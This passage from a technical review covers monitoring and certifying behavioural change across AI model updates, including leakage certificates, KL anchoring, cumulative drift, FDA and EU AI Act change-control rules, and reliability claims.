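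The people who bear the consequences of errors, or their representatives, should therefore decide which errors matter and how much of each is acceptable. Statisticians can then work out how many runs are needed to check those limits. The team that built the update should not do either task alone, because it usually wants to release the update. Where groups want incompatible behaviour and the system can offer a choice of settings, separate limits for each setting may work better than a compromise that suits nobody.

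### Accepting, rolling back and resetting the baseline

With a tolerance and an interval, the operator can decide in advance how to respond. The table is for an operator who accepts a fall of up to 2 points.

| Interval for the change, in points | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| −1.65 to −0.35 | Within the limit | Accept |
| −3.1 to +1.1 | Undecided | Keep the current version and collect more data |
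| −4.5 to −2.4 | Beyond the limit | Reject the update, or roll it back |

If a provider has already replaced a hosted model, an operator whose test results are inconclusive can't simply keep the current version and is left running the new one. Possible stopgaps are using an older dated snapshot, switching to another provider, having people review the affected answers, or withdrawing the system from the tasks in doubt. When setting a limit for a hosted model, the operator should specify which stopgap to use and how long to wait for a clear result before using it.

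A rollback is also a change, and it can harm users too. In the invented replay from the discussion of decision change rates, an update broke 30 answers and fixed 40. Undoing it restores the 30 but breaks the 40 again, and some users may have started to rely on those by then. Speed also matters, because a rollback takes time. OpenAI altered the system prompt late on the Sunday to reduce the harm, started the rollback on Monday and needed about 24 hours to complete it. Changing the prompt is often the quickest remedy, but it is another untested update, so it should be checked once the emergency is over.

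An operator that still has both versions of a model can try a partial rollback, sending only the risky inputs to the old version, but it is hard to know which inputs are risky. Sheng and Lu compared several warning signs across six model updates and six sets of questions, using open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new model's confidence in its answer worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. For harder maths and programming, it more often helped to measure how much the two versions' token probabilities differed. They showed that routing by such signs can work in principle, but most of the signs require access to the models' internals, and the operator has to keep paying to run the old model.

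A team that wants to adjust a rejected update and try again needs fresh test data. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the tolerance, and released any that passed an ordinary 5% test on one shared design. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. Loosening the tolerance after seeing the result has much the same effect as retrying until something passes, and it is harder to spot later.

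Once someone authorised to accept a change has done so, the operator can reset the baseline for daily alarms. But if each release only has to stay within 2 points of the previous one, five releases can take the system 10 points below where it started without any of them breaching the limit.

Balachandran's method for a series of updates doesn't prevent this. It splits a total error allowance, say 5%, across all future checks, giving about 3.0% to the first, 0.8% to the second and less to each later one, so the chance of ever issuing a false verdict stays below 5%. But if ten updates each truly lose 0.9 points and the tolerance is 1 point, a "safe" verdict would be correct for each, and the system would end up 9 points worse.

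Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference, or keeping a budget for the total loss. An operator can do this by adding one line to the limit, so that it reads, for example, "no more than 2 points below the previous release and no more than 3 below the January version". Dropping the January reference later, perhaps because the product is now used for something different, would change the limit, so whoever set the limit should make that decision.

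## Declaring in advance where an update may change behaviour

Operators update a system in order to change something, so any limit on total change has to leave room for the changes they intend. For example, Usama and Qadir trained an update to make a model file science and technology news under Business. Requests to classify news made up 8.9% of their traffic, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions on those requests.

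To see how much room, split the traffic in two. Let $m$ be the share of inputs inside the region where the operator wants changes, $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ the share of decisions that change there, and $\lambda$ the share that change everywhere else. The share of all decisions that change is then

$$\varphi = m\,\lambda_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,\lambda$$

For the news update, the first term is 0.089 × 0.237 = 2.1%, so a 2% limit on $\varphi$ would block the update even if it changed nothing else. A 5% limit would allow changes to 3.2% of the decisions on other topics. But for an update on medical questions, with $m$ = 18.4% and $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ = 22.1%, the first term is 4.1%, and the same 5% limit allows changes to only 1.1% of other decisions. The limit is therefore looser for the news update than for the medical one, and passing it doesn't show where the changes were. DISCERN's zero-marking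 verdict has the same weakness because it depends on the two versions rarely disagreeing.

Usama and Qadir instead limit only $\lambda$, which they call leakage. They require the developer to fix the region, which they call a "declared change envelope", before training the update.

### Fixing the region first

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer writes down the region. It can be a rule ("all news-classification requests"), a description in words that a fixed judge model applies, or a score with a fixed threshold.
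2. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of that text. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and changing even one character of the document gives a different string.
3. The developer trains the update, and the operator shadows it on fresh traffic.
4. The operator sets aside inputs inside the region. For every other input, it records whether the two versions made different decisions.
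5. The operator keeps recalculating an upper bound on leakage, and issues a certificate once the bound falls to the tolerance or below.

The traffic in step 3 needs no marking, but it must not have played any part in training or choosing the update.

The hash prevents a developer from choosing the region after training and drawing it around whatever had changed, which would always give zero leakage. Declaring every possible input would also give zero leakage, so each certificate must state what share of traffic the region covers. But the hash doesn't show when training began, so an outsider would need the training logs or the developer's word for that.

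The upper bound is anytime-valid, so the operator can check it as often as it likes. After $t$ inputs outside the region, of which $S$ changed, the evidence against a leakage of $p$ is

$$M_t(p) = \frac{B(1+S,\;1+t-S)}{p^{S}(1-p)^{t-S}}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a standard integral. As with a gambler's wealth, the operator rejects $p$ when $M_t(p)$ reaches 20, for 95% confidence. The upper bound is the largest $p$ that survives. If nothing has changed, the formula reduces to

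$$M_t(p) = \frac{1}{(t+1)(1-p)^t}$$

For a 2% limit, the operator needs $(t+1) \times 0.98^t$ to fall to 0.05, which first happens at $t$ = 451.

The factor $t+1$ is needed because the same calculation gives a valid bound at every tolerance at once, so the operator doesn't have to choose a tolerance in advance. An operator who does fix the 2% in advance can use a test for that tolerance alone, which needs 172 inputs. No valid test could use far fewer, because an update that leaks exactly 2% has a 5% chance of showing no change in about 149 inputs, and a shorter test would pass it more often than that.

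Updates that do leak take longer to test. With a 2% limit and a true leakage of 0.5%, the median number of inputs needed in simulation was 910 for the open version of the test and 385 for the fixed version. At 1.5% leakage, the medians were 10,350 and 5,310, and 9% of the open-version runs were still undecided after 20,000 inputs.

A developer who trains several candidates and releases the best has to divide the 5% error allowance among them. Usama and Qadir had four candidates per update and used 1.25% for each. They hashed the region but not the tolerance, so for the narrower test they had to split the allowance again over four possible tolerances. An operator can avoid this by including the tolerance and the list of candidates in the hashed text.

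Operators can also contain an update more simply by sending only the inputs inside the region to the new version and everything else to the old one. Leakage is then zero by construction. When a judge model sorted the inputs, it recognised only 63–77% of those that belonged in the region, and the system lost 10–25% of the intended change. The operator also has to keep running both models. If an exact rule defines the region, such as all requests from one internal application, routing is probably the better choice.

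### Where the changes landed

Most of the research measures how much real updates leak. The traffic was 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, with 70% reserved for auditing. The main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Usama and Qadir repeated some updates on Mistral-7B and on Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The table shows four updates trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Each cell gives the result for Qwen first, then Llama.

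| Update | Region's share of traffic | Decisions changed inside the region | Decisions changed outside it (leakage) | Share of all changes that fell inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 medical exam questions | 18.4% | 22.1%, 23.8% | 9.9%, 15.9% | 33.5%, 25.2% |
| 2,000 legal questions | 11.1% | 24.2%, 35.9% | 9.5%, 15.6% | 24.0%, 22.3% |
| Technology news filed under Business | 8.9% | 23.7%, 25.4% | 21.8%, 30.5% | 9.7%, 7.6% |
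| 400 false facts | 2.2% | 87.6%, 91.9% | 98.1%, 81.3% | 1.9%, 2.4% |

Across repeated runs, only about 7–36% of the changes caused by the medical, legal and news updates fell inside the declared region. Noise explains little of this, since the self-disagreement floor was below 1% for both models.

An accuracy test would have missed most of the damage from the medical and legal updates. Net accuracy outside the region moved by at most 1.3 points, although 7–13% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong. For Qwen's medical update, the figures imply that 4.4% of outside decisions went from wrong to right, 3.3% went from right to wrong, and 2.2% went from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. The news update was easier to catch because it lowered accuracy on other topics by 7–11 points.

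The news update leaked so much because the model partly learned to prefer the letter C. In the training examples, Science/Technology was always option D and Business always option C, and 82–84% of the model's changes on other topics were moves to C. Shuffling the options in training kept the intended change and cut leakage to 7.9% for Qwen and 11.4% for Llama. The false-facts update had a similar fault. Every training answer was one the model would previously have rejected as false, so Qwen learned to avoid the answers it would previously have chosen, and its accuracy outside the region fell to 7.6%, well below the 28.6% expected from guessing.

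These are small experimental updates, but ten fine-tuned models published by others behaved much like them. They changed 6–14% of decisions, and net accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. One of them, a Russian-language adaptation of Llama, changed 14.1% of decisions on English questions.

Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, also leaked about as much as, or more than, LoRA training on correct answers. Reinforcement learning on the decision, which rewards the model for choosing the desired answer, leaked less in all eight matched comparisons but still changed 7 to 29 times as many decisions as noise did. Larger models leaked only slightly less, and at 72 billion parameters leakage was still 7–15%, against a noise floor of 0.44%.

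If a developer can't keep changes inside a natural region, they might try to predict where the changes will occur and declare that region instead. A judge model's ratings of whether inputs fell within the update's described subject predicted changes outside the natural region no better than chance, and similarity to the training examples did no better. The old model's uncertainty predicted changes much better for the medical and legal updates, with an AUC of 0.86–0.91. Decisions where the old model was nearly tied changed 50–60% of the time, while those where it was very confident changed 0.1–0.4% of the time. A short pilot run of the same training also predicted the changes well in seven of eight cases. But to keep leakage down to 5%, the developer would have had to declare 19–40% of all traffic. A region that large, made up mostly of near-ties on unrelated subjects, would be hard to explain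 to anyone who relies on the system.

### Anchoring to the old model

Leakage closely tracked how far the update had moved the model's probabilities on inputs outside the region. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the old model gives option $i$ the probability $p_0(i)$ and the new one gives it $p_1(i)$, then

$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1) = \sum_i p_0(i)\,\ln\frac{p_0(i)}{p_1(i)}$$

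This is zero when the two versions agree exactly. Over 256 trained variants, covering all the update types and six models, the rank correlation between average divergence and leakage was 0.94. Part of the reason is mathematical. If $g$ is the gap between the old model's two most likely options, a decision can change only where

$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1) \ge \frac{g^2}{2}$$

If a model gives answer A a 60% probability and answer B 40%, the gap is 0.2, and a divergence of 0.02 may be enough to flip its answer. At 95% and 5%, the gap is 0.9 and the divergence has to reach at least 0.405. Variants with almost the same average divergence leaked from 1.4% to 5.2%, depending on whether the shifts occurred where the top two answers were nearly tied.

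The usual ways of making an update gentler don't control leakage directly. Shrinking the added weights to a quarter of their size still left 4.4–7.5% leakage, and it reduced the increase in technology articles moved to Business from 83 points to 36–45. A heavy enough penalty on divergence on the training questions themselves contained the update, but only by preventing the intended change, so the gain on the news task fell from 83 points to about zero.

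Anchoring applies the penalty to other inputs. The developer takes $n$ ordinary, unmarked requests from before the update and trains the new model, with weights $\theta$, to minimise

$$\text{task loss}(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\text{KL}\big(p_0^{(k)}\,\|\,p_\theta^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $p_0^{(k)}$ and $p_\theta^{(k)}$ are the old and new models' probabilities on request $k$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards learning the new task, and the second penalises moving away from the old model at the point where the model states its decision. Earlier researchers used similar penalties to stop models forgetting old skills. The results below are for $\beta = 1$.

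| Update | Leakage, Qwen | Leakage, Llama | Intended gain in points, Qwen | Intended gain in points, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% → 3.3% | 15.9% → 5.2% | 2.2 → 2.2 | 1.3 → 2.5 |
| Legal | 9.5% → 2.2% | 15.6% → 3.1% | 8.1 → 6.9 | 8.8 → 11.7 |
| News | 21.8% → 1.6% | 30.5% → 2.7% | 82.7 → 84.3 | 83.1 → 83.9 |

Part of the improvement on news comes from removing the preference for the letter C, but anchoring still cut leakage about fourfold compared with the shuffled version of the update.

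None of the ordinary LoRA updates could be certified, even at a 5% limit. With anchoring, all six combinations of update and model were certified at that limit after 200 to 1,750 unmarked inputs, but only Qwen's news update also passed at 2%. A 5% limit is not very demanding, since it allows 50,000 of every million decisions outside the region to change, but it is far below the rate of change the same updates caused without anchoring.

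The clearest drawback of anchoring appeared in Qwen's medical update. On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, ordinary training gained 2.8 points, while anchored training gained 1.5 to 2.2. Llama had no such loss. Anchoring also removes accidental benefits, such as the 1.1 points that Qwen's medical training added on other subjects.

Anchoring requires anchor requests in the same format as the traffic the operator wants to protect. Multiple-choice questions from unrelated collections worked nearly as well as the operator's own, but ordinary chat text barely helped. Anchoring also requires training steps small enough for the penalty to work. When Usama and Qadir retrained all the weights at a typical learning rate, anchored versions still leaked 12–20%, and a rate ten times lower reduced this to 1.6–2.9%. Mistral did not pass reliably at any setting they tried.

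They also retrained 13 anchored candidates, using other training methods and model sizes, and audited them on questions held out throughout. Twelve passed at 5%, but for three of these the gain on medical questions was too small to distinguish from zero. An update that does nothing would pass too, so a certificate is useful only alongside evidence that the intended change happened.

A developer needs the weights, or at least control of the training, to anchor an update, so an operator of a hosted model can only ask the provider to do it. The operator could still run the audit if the provider kept both the old and new versions available for long enough and said in advance what the new version was for.

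### Drift over several updates

Small leaks can add up. Suppose a system goes through $T$ updates, each with its own region $E_t$, and let $\ell_t$ be the share of all traffic that lies outside $E_t$ and changes in update $t$. If the first and last versions decide an input differently, at least one update must have changed it. If the input also lies outside every declared region, that change was a leak. The total drift outside all the regions therefore satisfies

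$$P\big(d_0(x) \ne d_T(x),\; x \notin E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_T\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t$$

The operator can divide the error allowance among the updates, as in Balachandran's method for a series of releases, and then replace each $\ell_t$ with its certified upper bound.

This guarantee covers the whole history of updates, which a series of separate "safe" verdicts doesn't. But it weakens with every update. At 5% each, the sum reaches 100% after 20 updates, and the guarantee then rules nothing out. It also covers fewer inputs over time, because each new region adds inputs on which the system may have changed without limit. The four regions in the experiments together contain about 41% of the traffic.

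Usama and Qadir applied the medical, legal, news and facts updates one after another, this time mixing true facts with the false ones. The table shows how many decisions outside all four regions differed from the original model's.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates, measured drift | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Anchored updates, measured drift | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Anchored updates, sum of the four certified bounds | 12.0% | 17.6% |
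| Anchored updates, one certified bound from comparing first and last versions | 5.2% | 6.8% |

The sum of the four bounds is two to three times the true drift, probably partly because successive updates tend to change the same near-ties, which the sum counts each time. Each bound also has its own safety margin. Comparing the latest version directly with the original gives a much tighter answer, so an operator should keep the original model for as long as possible and use the sum only when the original is gone.

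Each audit also needs fresh traffic if the operator uses its result to decide what to release. If the same traffic is reused, the next model depends on the data used to audit it, and the calculation no longer holds. The operator can still reuse the data if the error allowance covers every possible sequence of releases. With four candidates at each update, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences by the fourth update.

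### What a certificate leaves out

Nearly all the evidence concerns questions with a fixed set of answers. The certificates mostly held when models wrote out their answers to the same questions, and five of the six anchored LoRA updates still passed at 5%. They did not hold for other kinds of text. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems changed only 3.4% of multiple-choice decisions outside the declared region, enough to pass at 5%, but it changed the substance of 36.3% of short factual answers, compared with 5.9% for re-batching alone.

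For open-ended chat, no update could be certified at a limit of 5% or even 10%, and neither could an unchanged model. Anchored Qwen updates changed the substance of 23–25% of chat answers, compared with a noise floor of 21.4%, so anchoring may well be working there. But a limit of a few per cent can't be checked against that much noise. Operators of chat products would need either serving software that removes the noise or a way to certify only the change above the noise floor. Usama and Qadir leave the second option as an open problem.

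Leakage is an average, so a low value can hide large changes in a small group. If questions from one profession make up 4% of the traffic outside the region, an update could change every one of those decisions and still meet a 5% limit. The false-facts update had a similar effect on questions about neighbouring facts, even with anchoring. Any group that matters needs its own certificate and share of the error allowance.

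The guarantee also holds only for traffic like the audited traffic. If each kind of input outside the region becomes at most twice as common, the share of all traffic that leaks can at most double. The guarantee gives no bound for kinds of request that never appeared in the audit. The updates were small, each with a few thousand examples and a single purpose, so the results are weak evidence about a provider's full retraining of a model.

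The certificate tests only whether changes stay inside the declared region. A change outside the region counts as leakage even if it is beneficial, and the certificate does not measure whether changes inside the region are good. An operator still needs the non-inferiority tests and negative flip rates from ordinary limit-setting to judge the changes it asked for.

### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

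In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. A manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for manufacturers that retrain their software often. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, so that the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

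The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The recommendations are not binding, though the manufacturer's duty to keep to an authorised plan is. The FDA's 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes, with the reason for each, how often updates will come, and whether they are automatic |
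| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will handle data, retrain, test performance and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks |

Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and extending the device's authorised use to a particular group of patients within the original population. The device's intended use must stay the same. The FDA wants test data that are independent of the training data, generally from different clinical sites, and representative of the patients who will use the device. Manufacturers should state on the label that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance.

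If an update misses its acceptance criteria or the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol, releasing the update will probably require a new application. The law generally treats a device that deviates from its plan as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

Many devices reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a plan, the comparison has to use the version from before any changes under that plan. This rule limits drift, because a series of small planned updates can't lower the standard for the next product, at least until the FDA has cleared the modified version in a new application.

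### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. High-risk systems include some biometric identification systems and safety components of certain medical devices. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the current user continues to use the system. The Commission's *Recital 128* describes this as a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change of intended purpose.

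Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn in use, and to its performance, don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation (full text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*). The recital describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This exemption is narrower than the American scheme, which also covers manual retraining. It doesn't obviously cover the updates in Usama and Qadir's experiments, which people trained and would install deliberately. A provider that retrains by hand would have to rely instead on the Act's general definition of a substantial modification.

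None of this binds providers of high-risk systems yet. The main duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

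Under the same regulation, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly. The provider must then comply in full, including the conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The regulation gives no threshold for a significant design change, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning a model would count.

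### How far a certificate would satisfy a regulator

According to Usama and Qadir, both schemes depend on evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the developer had declared it would, and their certificate provides that evidence. The certificate would give the two authorities part of what they want.

| What the authority needs to establish | What the certificate contributes |
|---|---|
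| The developer described the change beforehand | A dated commitment, but the authority needs to read the text behind the hash |
| The change stayed within the description | Direct evidence, if the description names a set of inputs and the outputs are decisions |
| The updated system is safe and effective, or still complies | Nothing, because this requires correct answers or patient outcomes |
| Every group of patients or users is still well served | Only whether their results changed, and only for groups with their own audit |

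Declaring in advance where behaviour may change works best for a narrow update. Suppose a manufacturer of software that reads chest X-rays plans to retrain it on more images of children. The declared region is "patients under 18", and a certificate could show that readings for adults had rarely changed. The manufacturer would still have to prove that the readings for children were good enough. But if the plan is to retrain on new data to improve accuracy for everybody, the region includes every patient, so there is nothing outside it to certify.

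Systems that keep learning, which the EU exemption describes, are a harder case because each automatic adaptation is a new version with its own possible leaks. If a system adapted daily and each day's version had a 5% certificate, the summed bound would be useless in less than three weeks. A provider could instead keep the originally assessed version and compare the current one with it every month, on fresh traffic and outside the changes the provider had described. It would also need a rule for the time between audits, because a monthly audit can't undo decisions the system has already made.

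## What change monitoring can support in a reliability claim

A tolerance limits how much an update may change behaviour, and a leakage certificate limits where behaviour may change. A bank that has checked both still needs a reliability claim to know how often its support assistant will give customers wrong advice next month.

The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts this definition to language models by counting tasks instead of hours. In its method, HIP-LLM, reliability is the probability that the system completes a stated number of future tasks without failing, for a stated pattern of use.

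### What the claim has to specify

The pattern of use is the operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of demand that users will make. The claim also needs a failure criterion, meaning a rule for which outcomes count as failures, and a procedure for deciding whether one has occurred. With those in place, the probability of failure on demand is

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_x P_{\text{op}}(x)\,q(x)$$

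Here $P_{\text{op}}(x)$ is the probability that the next demand is $x$, and $q(x)$ is the probability that the system fails on it. For a conventional program that always gives the same answer to the same demand, $q(x)$ is either 0 or 1. If tasks are independent, the chance of completing $N$ of them without a failure is $(1-\text{pfd})^N$. With a pfd of 0.1%, the chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure is only 37%.

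A model can fail much more often for some users than for others. Zhao cites HIP-LLM's evaluation, in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a user's questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the model fails on 0.9 × 9.1% + 0.1 × 44.8% = 12.7% of them. With the proportions reversed, it fails on 41.2%.

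The profile also has to cover how people phrase each demand. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only a prompt's format moved a Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A fixed probe usually has one wording, so even a probe on the right subject may give a poor estimate of how often customers get a bad answer.

People disagree about what counts as a failure. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. They count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. Zhao leaves such choices to be made separately for each claim. That seems more practical, because a customer-support desk may not care about the reasoning behind a correct refund, and an assistant that passes every case to a person would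 be useless.

Zhao gives an example of a complete claim about an assistant that handles billing disputes. Each conversation is one demand, and it counts as a failure if the assistant gives materially wrong advice, discloses private account information, or falsely reports that the dispute has been resolved. The operator accepts the assistant only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is below 2.5%. The estimate is 1.8% but the bound is 2.9%, so the operator doesn't accept it. The true rate may still be below 2.5%, but the evidence is too weak to show it.

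*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with twelve measures in all. It evaluates 15 models and reports that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Change monitoring is more directly relevant to reliability in this sense, because consistency is part of it. Under the narrower definition, inconsistency matters only if it leads to failures or if the users require consistency, as they might when two customers bring identical disputes.

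### Stable and wrong, changing and acceptable

A system can behave the same way every day and fail every time. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of an agent that checks company accounts. They ran it 220 times on bundles of synthetic invoices, bank statements and other records, and 100 of the runs each contained one planted error, such as a total that didn't add up. The agent reported no findings for any document. It treated every document as an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents never received any. The agent missed all 100 errors, but a test for behavioural change would have passed it every day.

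A system's answers can also become wrong if they stay the same while the facts change, as happened with agents in Helm and colleagues' simulation that kept their first answers.

Making a system more repeatable doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents did not consistently become more reliable when the randomness was removed from their word choices. The paper suggests that randomness helps an agent adapt to small differences in its environment, such as a window that opens in a different place.

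Change is often harmless. An assistant may reword all its answers, or start handing a person some cases that it used to resolve correctly itself, without breaking any requirement.

Unusual behaviour is still a useful warning. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that a run was nearly three times as likely to fail if its sequence of tool calls departed from a reference sequence. An operator can check for such departures without knowing the right answer, and could use them to decide which runs to review first. But the finding gives only a relative risk. A threefold risk may be tolerable if the failure rate is otherwise 0.1%, but probably not if it is 10%.

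### Starting from the claim or from detection

Zhao argues that, before collecting evidence, assessors should specify who the users are, what service they require and which failures matter, because the purpose of a test determines which cases belong in it. Someone looking for faults will choose difficult and suspicious cases, while estimating how often a service fails requires cases that represent ordinary use. Zhao compares looking for faults to a driving lesson, in which the instructor repeats the hardest manoeuvres, and estimating the failure rate to a driving test.

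A count of changed probes, like a count of software faults, does not account for how often users meet the problem. In an old study of nine large IBM software products, Adams found that about a third of the faults examined would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's illustration, removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

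In the other approach, the operator first records behaviour and tests for change, then decides which changes are acceptable, and only later makes a reliability claim. Nobody seems to have proposed this order as a doctrine, so it is best understood as an arrangement of existing methods. Boston and colleagues come closest, proposing that monitoring should first characterise the system, then detect errors in its work, and finally track reliability. But their stages follow the system's maturity rather than the development of anyone's preferences, and they tested only the first stage. Xie also puts the question "Has the system's behavior changed?" at the centre of monitoring, but wants the operator to design the monitoring and the statistical guarantees together.

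Starting with detection makes sense mainly for a practical reason. The provider may withdraw a version before anyone has agreed on a failure criterion, but people can still grade its saved answers later. However, the operator may save answers to the wrong questions. If the reliability claim turns out to concern Spanish-speaking customers with billing disputes, a year of answers to general-knowledge probes will do almost nothing to support it.

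Zhao's order avoids that waste, but it requires the operator to know at the outset who will use the service and how, which is often unclear before launch. Zhao also acknowledges that nobody has validated the full procedure. Waiting to record anything until the claim is ready would lose the baseline, but Zhao doesn't propose this and suggests light monitoring between full assessments.

The two approaches are therefore compatible if the operator uses them for different needs. Recording should start at once, with as much real traffic as privacy allows. The operator should state the claim before drawing the sample that will test it, because an operator who chooses the failure criterion after seeing the results could easily choose one that the system passes. Older recordings can still contribute if the operator knows how likely each case was to enter the sample. For example, if a type of request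 makes up 1% of use but 10% of the recordings, each of those recordings should get a tenth of the weight it would have without adjustment. Weighting can't correct for requests that nobody recorded.

### What each kind of evidence contributes

| Evidence | What it contributes to a reliability claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change detection | A reason to stop relying on earlier test results | Whether failures have become more or less common |
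| Diagnosis | Which component changed, and so which tests to repeat | How often the changed component causes a failure |
| Limits on acceptable change | Much of the failure criterion, and the people entitled to set it | Whether the baseline was good enough |
| A leakage certificate | The inputs on which most earlier decisions still stand | Whether those decisions were right |
| Usage records and research on users | The operational profile | Whether the system meets their needs |

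Limits on change need adjusting before they can serve as failure criteria, because they are relative to an earlier version. "No more than 2 points below the January version" is a sensible limit for an update, but the January version may have given wrong advice to one customer in ten. A reliability claim needs an absolute standard for each outcome, such as "the advice states the correct amount and deadline".

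Change monitoring can't supply the operational profile, because fixed probes hold the inputs constant. Zhao suggests using service records to estimate how often common demands occur, and targeted collection to cover rare but serious ones. Complaints and ratings are a poor substitute, since only some users leave them. If the records are too sparse to estimate frequencies precisely, the operator can calculate the failure rate for several plausible profiles and report the range.

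Detection is most valuable for showing when old evidence may no longer apply. Xie advises that after an alarm, the operator may need to suspend earlier guarantees and rebuild them for the new behaviour. The lack of an alarm is weaker evidence, because a monitor that samples a few hundred answers would probably miss a fivefold rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5%.

### How much evidence survives an update

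Suppose an operator draws $n$ independent trials from the operational profile, marks every outcome correctly, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the operator can rule out any $p$ that makes that chance 5% or less. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, the operator therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} = 2{,}994.2$$

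or 2,995 trials.

To pass this test dependably, a system needs a true failure rate far below the claimed limit. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,740 trials, and the operator has to choose between the two designs before starting.

The provider then updates the model. To see how much of the old evidence still applies, the operator can combine the zero-failure test with the bound on changed decisions. This combination, including the figures below, is a new calculation and doesn't come from any of the papers. If both versions face the same traffic and the same marking rule, the new version can fail on an input only if the old one also failed or the decision changed. So

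$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + \text{DCR}$$

where DCR is the decision change rate. The inequality rests on the same observation as Balachandran's method and, like that method, doesn't cover open-ended answers that a judge has to grade.

If the operator has certified that the update changes at most 2% of decisions, the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. The original bound and the 2% limit each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the operator can be only 90% confident that both are right. After five such updates, the bound would be 10.1%, and confidence that all six statements are right could be as low as 70%.

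The 2,995 marked trials now support only a weak claim. An operator who discarded them and ran 109 new trials without a failure could make the same 2.1% claim at the same 90% confidence. A leakage certificate supports even less, because it covers only inputs outside the declared region. A claim about all traffic must also add the changes inside that region.

The bound is weak partly because it treats every changed decision as a possible failure, though this is often realistic for a highly reliable system. If each input has only one right decision, the old version made it 99.9% of the time, and an update really changed 2% of the decisions, then nearly all of those changes must be from right to wrong. The updated version would fail on at least 1.9% of inputs.

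To keep the bound near 0.1%, the operator would need a much stricter limit on change. A limit of 0.01% would give a bound of 0.11%, but this limit is far below the self-disagreement floors in the null tests described earlier, and Usama and Qadir point out that an operator cannot certify raw decisions below the floor. The floor should be lower for a system this reliable. Where there is only one right decision, two runs can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so a system with a 0.1% failure rate can disagree with itself on at most 0.2% of inputs, which could still be 20 times the limit. Even with no noise, certifying a limit of 0.01% would take about 30,000 inputs with no changed decisions.

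Critical functions therefore need fresh marked tests after an update. If several decisions can be acceptable for the same input, such as answering a question or passing it to a qualified person, the operator may save work by marking only the inputs on which the old and new versions disagree. Suppose the versions disagree on 200 of 10,000 fresh inputs, and marking those 200 reveals no new failures, meaning cases where only the new version failed. New failures then affect at most 0.03% of inputs at 95% confidence. Adding this to the old version's 0.1% bound gives a bound of 0.13% for the new version, at a joint confidence of at least 90%. This requires marking 200 cases instead of 2,995. But each new failure found raises the bound, and there will be many if the function has only one acceptable decision per input.

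### What the certification proposals certify

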